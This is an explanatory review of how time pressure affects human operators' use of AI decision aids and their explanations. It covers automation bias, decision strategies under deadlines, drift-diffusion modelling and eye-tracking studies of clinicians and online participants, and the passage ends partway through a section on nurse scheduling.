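# Time pressure and the use of AI explanations by human operators

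## What time pressure, explanations and automation bias are

Hospitals, border agencies, airlines and many other organisations use automated systems that recommend an answer and leave the final decision to a person. Part of that person's job is to catch the system's mistakes. To make this easier, designers often show the reasons for a recommendation next to it. Discussing whether those reasons help someone who has only seconds or minutes for each case requires a few terms that researchers don't always use in the same way.

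Passport control is a convenient example. At US airports, an officer of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs each arriving traveller, and a face-recognition system compares the picture with a gallery of earlier ones from passports, visas and other government encounters. If the system reports a match, the officer then decides whether to admit the traveller. If it finds no match, the officer scans the passport and the system compares the live picture with the one in the document. *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), reports that CBP processed 51.1 million travellers with this technology between May 2019 and September 2021.

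The officer here is the *operator*, the person who must accept, change or reject a recommendation as part of a job. The face-recognition system is a *decision aid*, and "match" is its *advice*. The screen could also show a similarity score of 0.71, or shade the parts of the face that counted most towards the result. Either addition would be an *explanation*, meaning information given with the advice about why the system gave it. The score is a thin explanation because it shows how alike the software found the two photographs but not what made the faces alike. It also means little to an officer who doesn't know the threshold for a match. In its *Best Practice Operational Guidelines* for automated passport gates, the European border agency Frontex leaves it to each border authority to calibrate that threshold. A score of 0.71 is well above a threshold of 0.5 but barely above one of 0.7.

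Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the broader term *transparency* for showing operators a system's reasoning, data or expected outcomes. *Verification*, by contrast, means checking the advice against the original evidence, which at the passport desk means comparing the photograph with the traveller. An officer can read "0.71" carefully without looking at either face. The order of work also matters. In an *advice-first* arrangement, the officer sees the verdict before forming a view. In a *judgement-first* arrangement, the officer records their own view before seeing the verdict.

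### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let a decision aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, credit the concept to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced it in 1996. The aviation industry had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error, using computers to work out fuel-efficient routes and diagnose faults, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that these computers were creating opportunities for new errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had airline pilots fly scenarios that contained such opportunities, and attributed the errors to using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also tried making the pilots more accountable, which had no significant effect on performance.

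*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, distinguished two kinds of error. An *omission error* happens when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it. A *commission error* happens when a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it.

One of Skitka's experiments measured both. Eighty undergraduates used a desktop flight simulation in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, followed their position on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events,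 while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. The omission result is good evidence that the aid caused the misses, because it has a comparison group. The commission result has none, since students working alone had no instructions from an aid to follow, so 3.92 is best read as a base rate for students doing this particular task.

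Whether a mistake counts as an omission or a commission error can depend on how an organisation has set up the aid. At a staffed desk, a wrong "match" is advice, and an officer who follows it makes a commission error. At a bank of automatic gates, an officer at a monitoring station reacts to whatever the system reports. If a gate wrongly accepts an impostor, the system may report nothing, so missing that person is an omission error. Such errors are also hard to count afterwards. Auditors at DHS OIG acknowledged that their figures left out travellers with false documents whom the system had not flagged. An aid that doesn't flag a problem usually gives no explanation either, so people's hopes for explanations mostly concern commission errors.

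*Complacency*, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system less closely than it warrants, often because it has worked well so far and something else needs attention. An officer whose gaze drifts from the gate monitors is complacent, while one who looks straight at the traveller but relies on the word "match" to decide shows automation bias. Researchers disagree about how distinct the two are. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note the dispute and then use the terms interchangeably. That is defensible for omission errors, where an observer can't tell a lapse in monitoring from a decision to leave the job to the machine. It works less well for commission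 errors, where the operator has plainly received the advice and the issue is what they did with it.

*Overreliance* is a more common word in research on AI, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the term because it suggests that the errors are caused by relying too much. The obvious remedies would then be training and stricter procedures, which don't address every reason why people make such errors. For example, the students in Skitka's study believed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed its wrong instructions anyway, which is hard to explain by excessive trust.

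Two further measures compare a person's first answer with their final one. The *weight of advice* is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). A *negative consultation* occurs when someone changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice.

### Four sources of time pressure

Time pressure means having less time than a person would choose to take. It can come from a fixed deadline, a visible timer, a brief display of the material, or a queue of cases and competing tasks. People often group these together, although they deprive the operator of different things.

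With a fixed deadline, the case closes at a set moment whether or not the operator has answered. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge needle that entered the red zone went back to normal after ten seconds, and a student who had not reacted by then had missed the event. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the tissue images that their pathology experts assessed.

A visible countdown timer is a milder form of time pressure if nothing happens when it reaches zero. The operator may feel hurried but has just as much time for the task, and can ignore the timer.

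Brief display limits how long people can see the evidence, but not how long they can think about it. Someone might see a face for one second and then have as long as they like to answer. But they can't look again, so they have to do any checking within that second or from memory.

Operators will probably recognise the last source of time pressure most readily. No single case has a time limit, but every extra second spent on one leaves less time for the others. The Frontex guidelines report field tests in which one border guard supervised between three and ten gates, and they advise against more than seven on arrivals because people can concentrate on only so many things at once. They also recommend that an operator watch a continuous flow of travellers for no longer than 30 minutes. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) describes visits to three British airports, where monitoring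 officers had to follow several outputs across one or two screens. British guidance also recommends 30 minutes and sets a maximum of one hour, but at Stansted the inspectors watched officers do the job for an hour and 45 minutes, and an officer at Luton told them of a stint of almost two hours.

A result from one of these situations may not hold in another. For example, a system might wrongly report a "match" and leave its explanation on the screen. Under a fixed deadline, an officer who reads the explanation has less time to look at the faces. If the faces are shown only briefly, the officer may rely on the explanation because there is nothing else left to consult. If a timer carries no penalty, some officers will overrun it, so an experiment may find no effect only because people ignored the clock. An officer with a queue can hurry through the easy travellers and spend a minute on a doubtful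 one. A ten-second deadline would prevent that, even if the average time per traveller were the same. The same officer may also be answering somebody's question when the explanation appears, and never see it.

Experiments often mix these sources of time pressure. Skitka's students had a ten-second window for each gauge event while also attending to a joystick, a map and several gauges. The experiment varied neither the window nor the number of tasks, so we can't tell how much either contributed to the errors. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier experiments found more dependence on automation under time constraints and others found less, and they suggest that the effect may depend on the task or the context. Differences in the kind of time pressure could explain part of this conflict.

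### From explanation to correction

The case for showing explanations to operators rests on an assumption: a person who can see why the system gave its advice is better placed to notice when the advice is wrong. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies, treat this as the purpose of explanations and transparency features, and conclude that explanations are often not enough to achieve it. It helps to spell out what the assumption requires. To catch a wrong "match" by way of an explanation, the officer has to

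1. notice the explanation,
2. read and understand it,
3. compare it with the evidence, in this case the traveller and the photograph,
4. reach a different view from the system's, and
5. act on that view in time.

If any step fails, the wrong advice stands unless the officer catches the mistake another way. The chance that every step succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If, for illustration, each step succeeds nine times in ten, the officer corrects about 59% of the wrong matches. If haste cuts the success rate of the comparison step alone to five in ten, the officer corrects about 33%, however clear the explanation is.

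The steps also share the same few seconds. An officer with eight seconds who spends three on the explanation has five left for the faces, and might do better to ignore the explanation and study the faces for all eight. But a good explanation can make verification quicker. For example, shading around one ear shows the officer where to look. The effect under time pressure should therefore depend on whether reading the explanation takes more time than it saves, which will differ between a shaded region and a paragraph of text.

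People seem to have trouble checking an aid's advice against the evidence even when they have no explanation to read. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and an accurate map on the same screen as the aid's messages, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions. In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka tested several remedies. Training students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference to commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message or having a second person help monitor. Students who were taught about commission and omission errors, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but this teaching had no effect on omission errors.

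People can also make the comparison without reaching a different view. Skitka contrasted operators who never look for other information with operators who see it and discount it in favour of the machine. A person may also look directly at the contradicting evidence and not take it in. These failures would call for different remedies. More time might help the operator who never looked, but it's less obvious why it would help one who looked and sided with the machine.

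An operator's ability to act in time depends partly on the organisation's rules and equipment. After covert tests in which officers did not always spot testers posing as impostors, CBP tightened its rules, and it later removed officers' power to override a mismatch for travellers aged 14 and over. An officer who can see that the system has wrongly rejected a genuine traveller must still send that person to secondary inspection, whatever explanation the screen shows. Neal reports that an officer at Heathrow who had no radio or desk telephone met a passenger who was the subject of an alert. A colleague rang the control room on a mobile phone, and eight minutes passed before a manager came to the desk and asked whether somebody had called.

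## How a short deadline changes the way people use information

Explanations take time to read, which can reduce the number of cases an operator completes. Suppose an operator spends 40 seconds on each case and completes 90 an hour, and a designer then adds a 60-word explanation to each case. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the explanation adds about 15 seconds to each case, and the operator completes about 65 an hour.

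Reading the explanation should help the operator catch more errors. If 8% of the advice is wrong and the explanation exposes 30% of those errors, an operator who reads it will catch an error in 2.4% of cases, or about one in 42. At 15 seconds per explanation, each error caught takes 15 ÷ 0.024 = 625 seconds of reading, a little over ten minutes. That is worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer, but probably not if it's a misfiled invoice. Only the reading speed comes from research; the other figures are illustrative.

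Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so a 60-word explanation takes them 12 to 21 seconds, and each catch takes about 500 to 860 seconds of reading. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower. Operators can't simply switch to a faster reading speed when time is short. Brysbaert found no evidence for an earlier theory that people have five reading speeds for different purposes, only for a difference between reading a text and scanning it. Someone who gets through 60 words in five seconds, or 720 words a minute, is almost certainly scanning. Scanning may be enough for an operator who has seen hundreds of explanations in the same format and knows which few words change from case to case.

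The budget leaves out any search time the explanation saves and any harm it does by persuading the operator to reject correct advice. It also assumes a queue, where reading the explanation reduces output by 25 cases an hour. With a fixed limit of 40 seconds per case, output would stay the same, but the operator would have only 25 seconds for the rest of the job.

### Working faster, using less and switching rules

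Psychologists have found that people commonly cope with a deadline in three ways. They can process the same information faster (*acceleration*), attend mainly to the information they consider most important (*filtering*), or switch to a simpler decision rule. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, looked for all three in the same study by recording what information people examined while making a choice.

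Sixteen undergraduates at Duke University worked through 40 problems, each a choice among four gambles with four possible payoffs apiece. The payoffs and their probabilities were hidden behind boxes on a screen. A box opened only while the student held the mouse cursor over it, so the software could log which boxes each student opened, in what order and for how long. On half of the problems, students had 15 seconds to look before they had to choose. On the other half they had no time limit, and in pilot studies students had taken about 50 seconds under that condition.

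Under the deadline, students spent 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67, and opened 16.7 boxes on average instead of 35.0. Opening fewer boxes saved more time than viewing each one faster. The students became only slightly more selective, with the share of viewing time spent on the most likely outcome rising from 37% to 40%.

The evidence that the students changed their decision rule is weaker. A student who evaluates each gamble as a whole will open boxes gamble by gamble, while one using a shortcut tends to compare all four gambles on a single outcome. On an index from −1 (all comparisons within an outcome) to +1 (all within a gamble), the students' score fell from −0.22 to −0.28 under the deadline, a shift that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Payne and colleagues also found that the students divided their time less evenly between outcomes, as they would if using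 shortcuts.

How much the deadline hurt students' choices depended on practice. Payne and colleagues scored choices on a scale where 0 is the result expected from random picking and 1 means always taking the gamble with the highest expected value. In the first half of the session, students scored 0.63 without a deadline and 0.33 with one. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without a deadline and 0.63 with one. So after about ten hurried problems, the deadline no longer lowered their scores. This is a reason for caution about any short experiment on time pressure, since it may test people before they have learnt to cope.

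In a second experiment, ten other students had 25 seconds. They too worked faster and opened fewer boxes, but they filtered less and showed no sign of adopting a new rule. Payne and colleagues suggested that people facing a deadline first speed up, then filter, and change their rule only when the pressure is severe. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing two small groups of students, and the change of rule was hard to detect even in the group with less time.

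Other research suggests that people differ in which response they favour. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, reviewed laboratory work by Ola Svenson, Maule and others, including an experiment in which people who accelerated more tended to filter less. This result fits poorly with a fixed order, in which people who filter should already have accelerated. It may instead reflect personal style, or how demanding each person found the task. The review also describes people who fall back on habit and people who ignore the deadline. In one experiment, a small group of participants gave all the late answers.

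Maule and Summers then asked 220 experienced managers and other professionals to describe a recent decision they had made under time pressure and to rate how much they had used each of 37 ways of adapting. The answers fell into six strategies, so people probably respond in a wider range of ways at work than the three seen in the laboratory. However, the answers rely on memory and can't be checked against a record of what information people looked at.

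What people filter out when hurried depends on what they think matters. In some experiments, hurried people concentrated on negative information, and in others they concentrated on positive information. Maule and Summers reconcile these findings by pointing out that different information was important in different tasks. An operator who regards the explanation as the main evidence about a case may therefore keep using it and neglect the original material, while one who regards it as secondary to the verdict will probably stop reading it before anything else.

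The habits people form under a deadline may also outlast it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 159 online participants prescribe medicines to fictional aliens by following sets of rules. The session had four five-minute blocks, and in alternate blocks the screen showed a 60-second countdown for each patient, with no penalty for overrunning. Participants worked faster with the countdown, whether or not they had help from an AI system. Those who began without the countdown and then had it for a block stayed fast when it was removed. Practice could explain some of this, because people tend to get faster at a new task anyway. On problems with no deadline, Payne's students also opened fewer boxes in the second half of the session. Still, an organisation that relaxes a time limit shouldn't assume that its operators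 will go back to working more slowly.

### When a simple rule is good enough

Using less information can be the better policy under a tight deadline. Payne and colleagues showed why with a computer simulation of ten decision rules. The most thorough rule multiplies the value of each feature by its importance, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. A much simpler rule, *elimination by aspects*, discards every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important feature, then does the same with the next feature until one option remains.

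To represent time pressure, Payne and colleagues limited the number of elementary steps a strategy could use, such as reading a value or comparing two of them. Full weighing took 160 steps on average. They scored strategies on a scale where random choice got 0 and full weighing got 1 if it could finish. With a limit of 50 steps, full weighing scored between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the type of problem, while elimination by aspects scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When time runs out, someone who weighs everything will have studied one or two options closely and will know nothing about the rest, whereas someone who checks every option on one important feature at least has a basis for comparing them. Elimination by aspects had the advantage only under severe pressure. With a limit of 100 steps, full weighing scored about 0.8 and beat it on every type of problem.

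Experts may do better still, because they have learned from experience which feature to check first. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) says that time pressure narrows attention to whatever stands out. But it adds, citing the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that experts in volatile settings often develop rules of thumb that support good decisions. The paper is an overview and reports no new experiment on this point. Maule and Summers cite experiments in which time pressure made people less susceptible to some errors, such as being swayed by trivial changes in a problem's wording.

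This is a good reason not to assume that a hurried decision is a bad one, but the argument needs care when the operator has a decision aid, because the simplest rule is then to accept its advice. In the earlier example, that rule takes no time and is right in 92% of cases, which may well be better than the operator would do alone. Skitka's students did better overall with an aid for much the same reason. But the organisation employs the operator to catch the aid's errors in the other 8% of cases, and an operator who always accepts the advice will miss them all.

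A passport officer who always compares the ears first is also using a simple rule, but it is based on the evidence, so the officer can reach a different answer from the system's. This kind of expertise could make a five-second check useful, but it doesn't help if the officer saves time by accepting the system's answer.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People sometimes accept advice even when no deadline forces them to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, although not necessarily a conscious one. A person can accept the advice with almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or using the explanation to check the advice. On this account, people engage when the benefit of being right outweighs the effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance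 only if it makes checking much easier.

In many earlier experiments, explanations had made no difference to overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations had been about as hard as doing the task. For example, going through an AI system's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a photographed meal is hardly less work than guessing the total without help.

In five studies testing the account, 731 online participants worked on mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one, which was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could be sure the suggestion was wrong.

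In the first study, highlighting reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes (50 squares by 50). The researchers found no clear reduction in the easy (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. They present the result for easy mazes as support for their prediction that explanations would make no difference there, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that. The difference between the two conditions in easy mazes was 0.16 on the scale of their statistical model, with a 95% interval from −1.68 to 2.17. That interval includes 1.74, the effect they found in hard mazes. The study therefore shows that explanations can help when a task is hard, but leaves open whether they help when it is easy.

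The later studies varied the effort needed to use the explanation and the reward for being right. When the researchers replaced the highlighting with a written list of moves ("left, left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong suggestions in both medium and hard mazes, and they did no better than people with no explanation. The list described the same path, but readers had to trace it onto the maze themselves. The easiest explanation to use turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, whether or not participants had an explanation.

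The final study measured how much people would give up for an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone, or earn less and see the explanation too. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the most a person would give up. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for highlighting than for the written list.

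Together these studies make a good case that effort and reward affect whether people check the AI's answers, but it is less certain how far this applies to real work. An explanation that shows a path going through a wall proves the AI's answer wrong, whereas most explanations of AI advice show which features counted towards a result and can't prove it wrong. A mistake in a maze also harms nobody. Most importantly for this section, Vasconcelos and colleagues set no deadline, so we can only infer what their account implies about time pressure.

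The inference is fairly direct, because time is one of the costs. Let *p* be the share of advice that is wrong, *q* the share of those errors that the explanation exposes, *t* the time it takes to use, and *L* the value of catching an error, measured in seconds of the operator's working time. Using the explanation is worthwhile when

$$p \times q \times L > t$$

In the opening example, spending 15 seconds reading the explanation is justified only when *L* exceeds 625 seconds, because 0.08 × 0.30 × *L* must exceed 15. As the queue grows, each second becomes more valuable, so the same error is equivalent to fewer seconds. *L* therefore falls, and reading becomes harder to justify. A quick explanation should remain worth reading under more time pressure than a slow one. If a highlighted region took three seconds to check and exposed the same share of errors, the threshold would fall to 125 seconds.

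A fixed deadline can make a quick explanation more useful. An operator who needs 40 seconds to check a case unaided but has only 20 must either accept the system's advice or guess. If an explanation permits a ten-second check, the operator can still disagree with the system for a good reason. The account therefore implies that deadlines widen the gap in usefulness between explanations that are quick to check and those that are slow.

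People don't always strike this balance well. The two experiments in *When time is money* had no deadline, but the longer people took to decide, the less they stood to gain. Subjects generally adapted, but their expected payoff was lower when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to save effort. An instruction to "take care" could have the same result in a busy workplace if it leads operators to spend extra time on cases where it gains little.

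### A model of hurried decisions

An operator who checks the AI's advice but stops sooner because time is short will probably accept more wrong advice. However, they would also make more mistakes with no advice at all. A drift-diffusion model can separate these two effects.

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff originally developed this model, and *Duration discrimination* clearly summarises the standard version. A person deciding between two answers gathers noisy evidence over time. The model represents this evidence as a marker moving between two bounds, one for each answer. On average the marker drifts towards the answer that the evidence supports, but it also wanders at random, and the person gives the answer whose bound the marker reaches first. The *drift rate* is the average speed at which evidence builds up. The distance between the bounds represents how much evidence the person requires,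 and a starting point closer to one bound represents a leaning towards that answer.

In this model, hurrying means moving the bounds closer together. According to *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission*, researchers can produce this change by asking people to favour speed over accuracy. Neerincx and colleagues suggest that time constraints may have the same effect. Closer bounds make the decision faster, but they also make it more likely that a brief run of misleading evidence will determine the outcome.

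Now suppose the system gives wrong advice. Let *a* be the distance between the bounds, *z* the distance from the starting point to the bound for the wrong advice, *v* the drift rate towards the correct answer and *s* the amount of noise. The probability that the person accepts the wrong advice is

$$P = \frac{e^{-2vz/s^2} - e^{-2va/s^2}}{1 - e^{-2va/s^2}}$$

With *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, this simplifies to (e^−z − e^−a) / (1 − e^−a). If the advice has no influence, the person starts halfway between the bounds. In that case, the person answers wrongly 12% of the time when the bounds are 4 apart (*z* = 2) and 27% of the time when they are 2 apart (*z* = 1).

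If the advice pulls the starting point 60% of the way from the correct bound to the wrong one, then with bounds 4 apart, *z* is 1.6 and *P* is (0.202 − 0.018) / (1 − 0.018), or 19%. With bounds 2 apart, *z* is 0.8 and *P* is (0.449 − 0.135) / (1 − 0.135), or 36%. Halving the distance between the bounds therefore cuts the average decision time by about 70% and nearly doubles acceptance of wrong advice.

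Haste made this person only slightly more dependent on the machine. Acceptance rose by about 18 percentage points, but 15 of those would have appeared without any influence from the advice, because the person was deciding on less evidence. Only the remaining 3 or so come from the way haste and the advice combine.

That conclusion depends on how the advice works, however. In the example, the pull of the advice shrinks along with the bounds, from 0.4 units to 0.2. Perhaps the advice is instead worth a fixed amount of evidence, however hurried the person is. Or it may act on the drift rate, by changing how the person reads the evidence from moment to moment. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes work by Strickland and colleagues that treats automated advice in this last way, as something that speeds up the build-up of evidence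 for one answer or slows it down for another. The same formula gives quite different results for these possibilities:

| Effect of the wrong advice | Wrong answers, bounds 4 apart | Wrong answers, bounds 2 apart | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Moves the start 60% of the way towards the advice | 19% | 36% | 18 points |
| Moves the start by a fixed 0.4 units | 19% | 48% | 29 points |
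| Cuts the drift rate from 0.5 to 0.3 | 23% | 35% | 12 points |

In the third row, nearly half of the increase comes from the advice. In the fourth, the advice has less influence when the person hurries. It adds 9 points to the error rate, compared with 11 when they take their time, because it has less time to distort the evidence. So even in this simple model, a deadline can increase or decrease dependence on a decision aid, which may be one reason experiments disagree. To find out which happened, researchers need to know how often people under the same deadline make the same mistake without advice, not just whether overreliance rose.

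Experiments can also show which part of the model changes. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46 online participants agreed or disagreed with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. The advice was attributed to an AI system in one block and to other participants in another. People accepted 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the incorrect advice, and the supposed source made no clear difference to how often they agreed. But they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice with the AI label. A related model, in which evidence for agreeing races against evidence for disagreeing, attributed the delay to a higher threshold. In this model, participants needed more evidence before responding to the AI system's advice but gathered it at the same rate.

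In a second experiment, van Maanen and colleagues described the human advisers as expert radiologists, and participants were still more cautious about advice from AI. The participants were not clinicians. They were prompted to answer quickly, but the experiment did not compare different levels of time pressure, so we can't tell whether their caution would persist under a tighter deadline. The result does suggest that the amount of evidence people want before they accept advice doesn't depend only on time pressure.

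An explanation could affect both the drift rate and the distance between the bounds. A useful explanation makes the evidence clearer, which raises the drift rate towards the correct answer. If it raised the rate from 0.5 to 0.8 for an operator whose starting point is 60% of the way towards the wrong advice, acceptance of that advice would fall from 19% to 8% with the bounds 4 apart, and from 36% to 25% with the bounds 2 apart. But reading the explanation takes time. If this forces an operator to use the narrower bounds instead of the wider ones, acceptance rises from 19% without the explanation to 25% with it, so the operator catches fewer errors even though the evidence is clearer.

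## How much attention people give to AI explanations

Reading the explanation in that last example took time, and many people save that time by barely reading explanations. Researchers have measured how long people look at AI explanations and what else they look at, but mostly in studies without a deadline. We can't learn from these studies how a deadline changes attention. But they do show how much attention people give explanations when they can take as long as they like, and an operator in a hurry will rarely be able to give more.

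### An instruction that most people missed

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats and ended up asking whether people read the explanations at all. They analysed the answers of 283 people recruited online. Each participant saw the records of 15 Portuguese university students, including grades, family background and unpaid fees, and predicted whether each student would finish the degree or drop out. Participants made their own prediction first, then gave a final answer after seeing the AI system's suggestion. The system was right about 11 of the 15 students. Spillner and colleagues report no deadline.

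Some participants saw only the AI system's suggestion. The others also saw how much each fact had counted towards it, shown as coloured highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or a written text. In the second round of the study, which used the charts and texts, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations. The instruction was to choose the wrong answer, against both the evidence and the AI system's suggestion. Of the participants who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although they all passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire.

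That figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already given the right answer and the AI system agreed, so participants had little reason to read on. Some people may even have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

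The timings are more informative because they cover all the cases. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words at the average speed Brysbaert found, and participants also had to read the suggestion, decide and click in that time. The median time for the final answer was 5.9 seconds. The mean was higher, at 13.2 seconds, because a few people took several minutes.

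Compared with people who saw no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three formats conveyed the same kind of information. Spillner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the length and complexity of the formats. A long viewing time may therefore mean only that an explanation is slow to read.

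Participants also spent only 54% as long on their final answer when the AI system agreed with their first one. This is a sensible way to save effort, since an answer is more likely to be right when a person and a system that are both fairly accurate reach it separately. But sometimes both are wrong, and then the explanation may be the only thing on the screen that could reveal the mistake. When the system agreed with them, participants changed their answer in just 0.68% of cases, so explanations can have corrected very few of these shared errors.

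Quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones. Participants were right 75.1% of the time when they gave their final answer within two seconds, and 66.8% when they took more than 20. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people often got what they needed from a glance. People probably also spent longer on harder cases, which would lower the accuracy of slow answers. Participants could have done just as well without reading any explanations. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the suggestions to 72.3% afterwards, and accepting every suggestion would have given them 73%.

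More time with an explanation also did not reliably help people tell good advice from bad. When the system's answer differed from theirs, participants with no previous experience of AI who saw a text explanation switched to the system's answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. These percentages come from a small subgroup in an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that time spent on an explanation should not be treated as a sign of careful checking.

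### What physicians looked at when the advice was dangerous

Online participants have little reason to care about a stranger's degree, so a study of professionals doing something closer to their own job is a useful comparison. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used glasses with built-in cameras to record where 19 intensive-care physicians looked in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses recommended by a fictitious AI system, with four explanations, and the physician could revise the prescription. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously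 high or low.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. They made an average of 962 fixations on it (moments when the eye rests on one spot), compared with 704 when the advice was safe. The average fixation lasted at least 135 milliseconds, so they spent more than two minutes looking at the screen in the unsafe cases, which is more time than most operators with a queue of work could spend.

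The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra looking almost entirely to the recommendation itself. However, the difference was 25%, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few physicians to detect a difference reliably, so it remains unclear whether physicians look more at explanations when the advice is unsafe.

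The physicians may also have had little to gain from looking harder at the explanations. The researchers showed the same explanations for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they had not designed them to expose unsafe advice. They did this to keep the experiment simple, and list it as a limitation.

Blink rates also suggest that the physicians concentrated less on the AI material than on the patient's information, since people usually blink less when concentrating. The physicians blinked about 12 times a minute when looking at the chart, the monitor and the mannequin, and about 24 times a minute when looking at the AI recommendation and explanations.

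*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what physicians decided in the same experiment. The experiment involved 38 physicians, but the eye-tracking equipment worked for only half of them, and senior physicians were underrepresented in that half. Both papers use the same gaze data, so the second does not replicate the first. Festor and colleagues state that the physicians were under no time pressure. The researchers had planned for about seven minutes per patient, and the 19 physicians with gaze data took 5.4 minutes on average.

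The researchers asked each physician whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians said they would stop it for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In some of the remaining unsafe cases, they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have prevented the treatment too. In total, they said they would stop the treatment or asked for a senior opinion in 92% of the unsafe cases.

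The physicians did this without looking any more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the physicians wanted to find out what had gone wrong with the recommendation. But these physicians had examined the patient only minutes earlier and had already chosen a dose. The AI system's unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians could compare them with their own doses from memory, which eye tracking can't detect.

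An operator who sees the advice first has no dose of their own to compare it with, and one who has spent only ten seconds on the case has fewer details to recall. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation could not reproduce the competing priorities and time pressure of a real intensive-care unit, so we can't infer from their 83% figure how many dangerous recommendations a hurried physician would stop.

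### Reading the explanation and checking the advice

Two eye-tracking studies from 2026 help distinguish attention to an explanation from verification. In one, explanations drew people's eyes away from the evidence, while in the other, people with access to explanations looked at the evidence for longer.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shifts, such as giving a nurse the day off instead of an early shift. Of the 16 hospital staff who took part, 12 were ward managers or their assistants and regularly planned shifts. Participants accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, and the researchers varied which set came first. The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants wore eye-tracking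 glasses and described their thoughts aloud. The researchers report no deadline.

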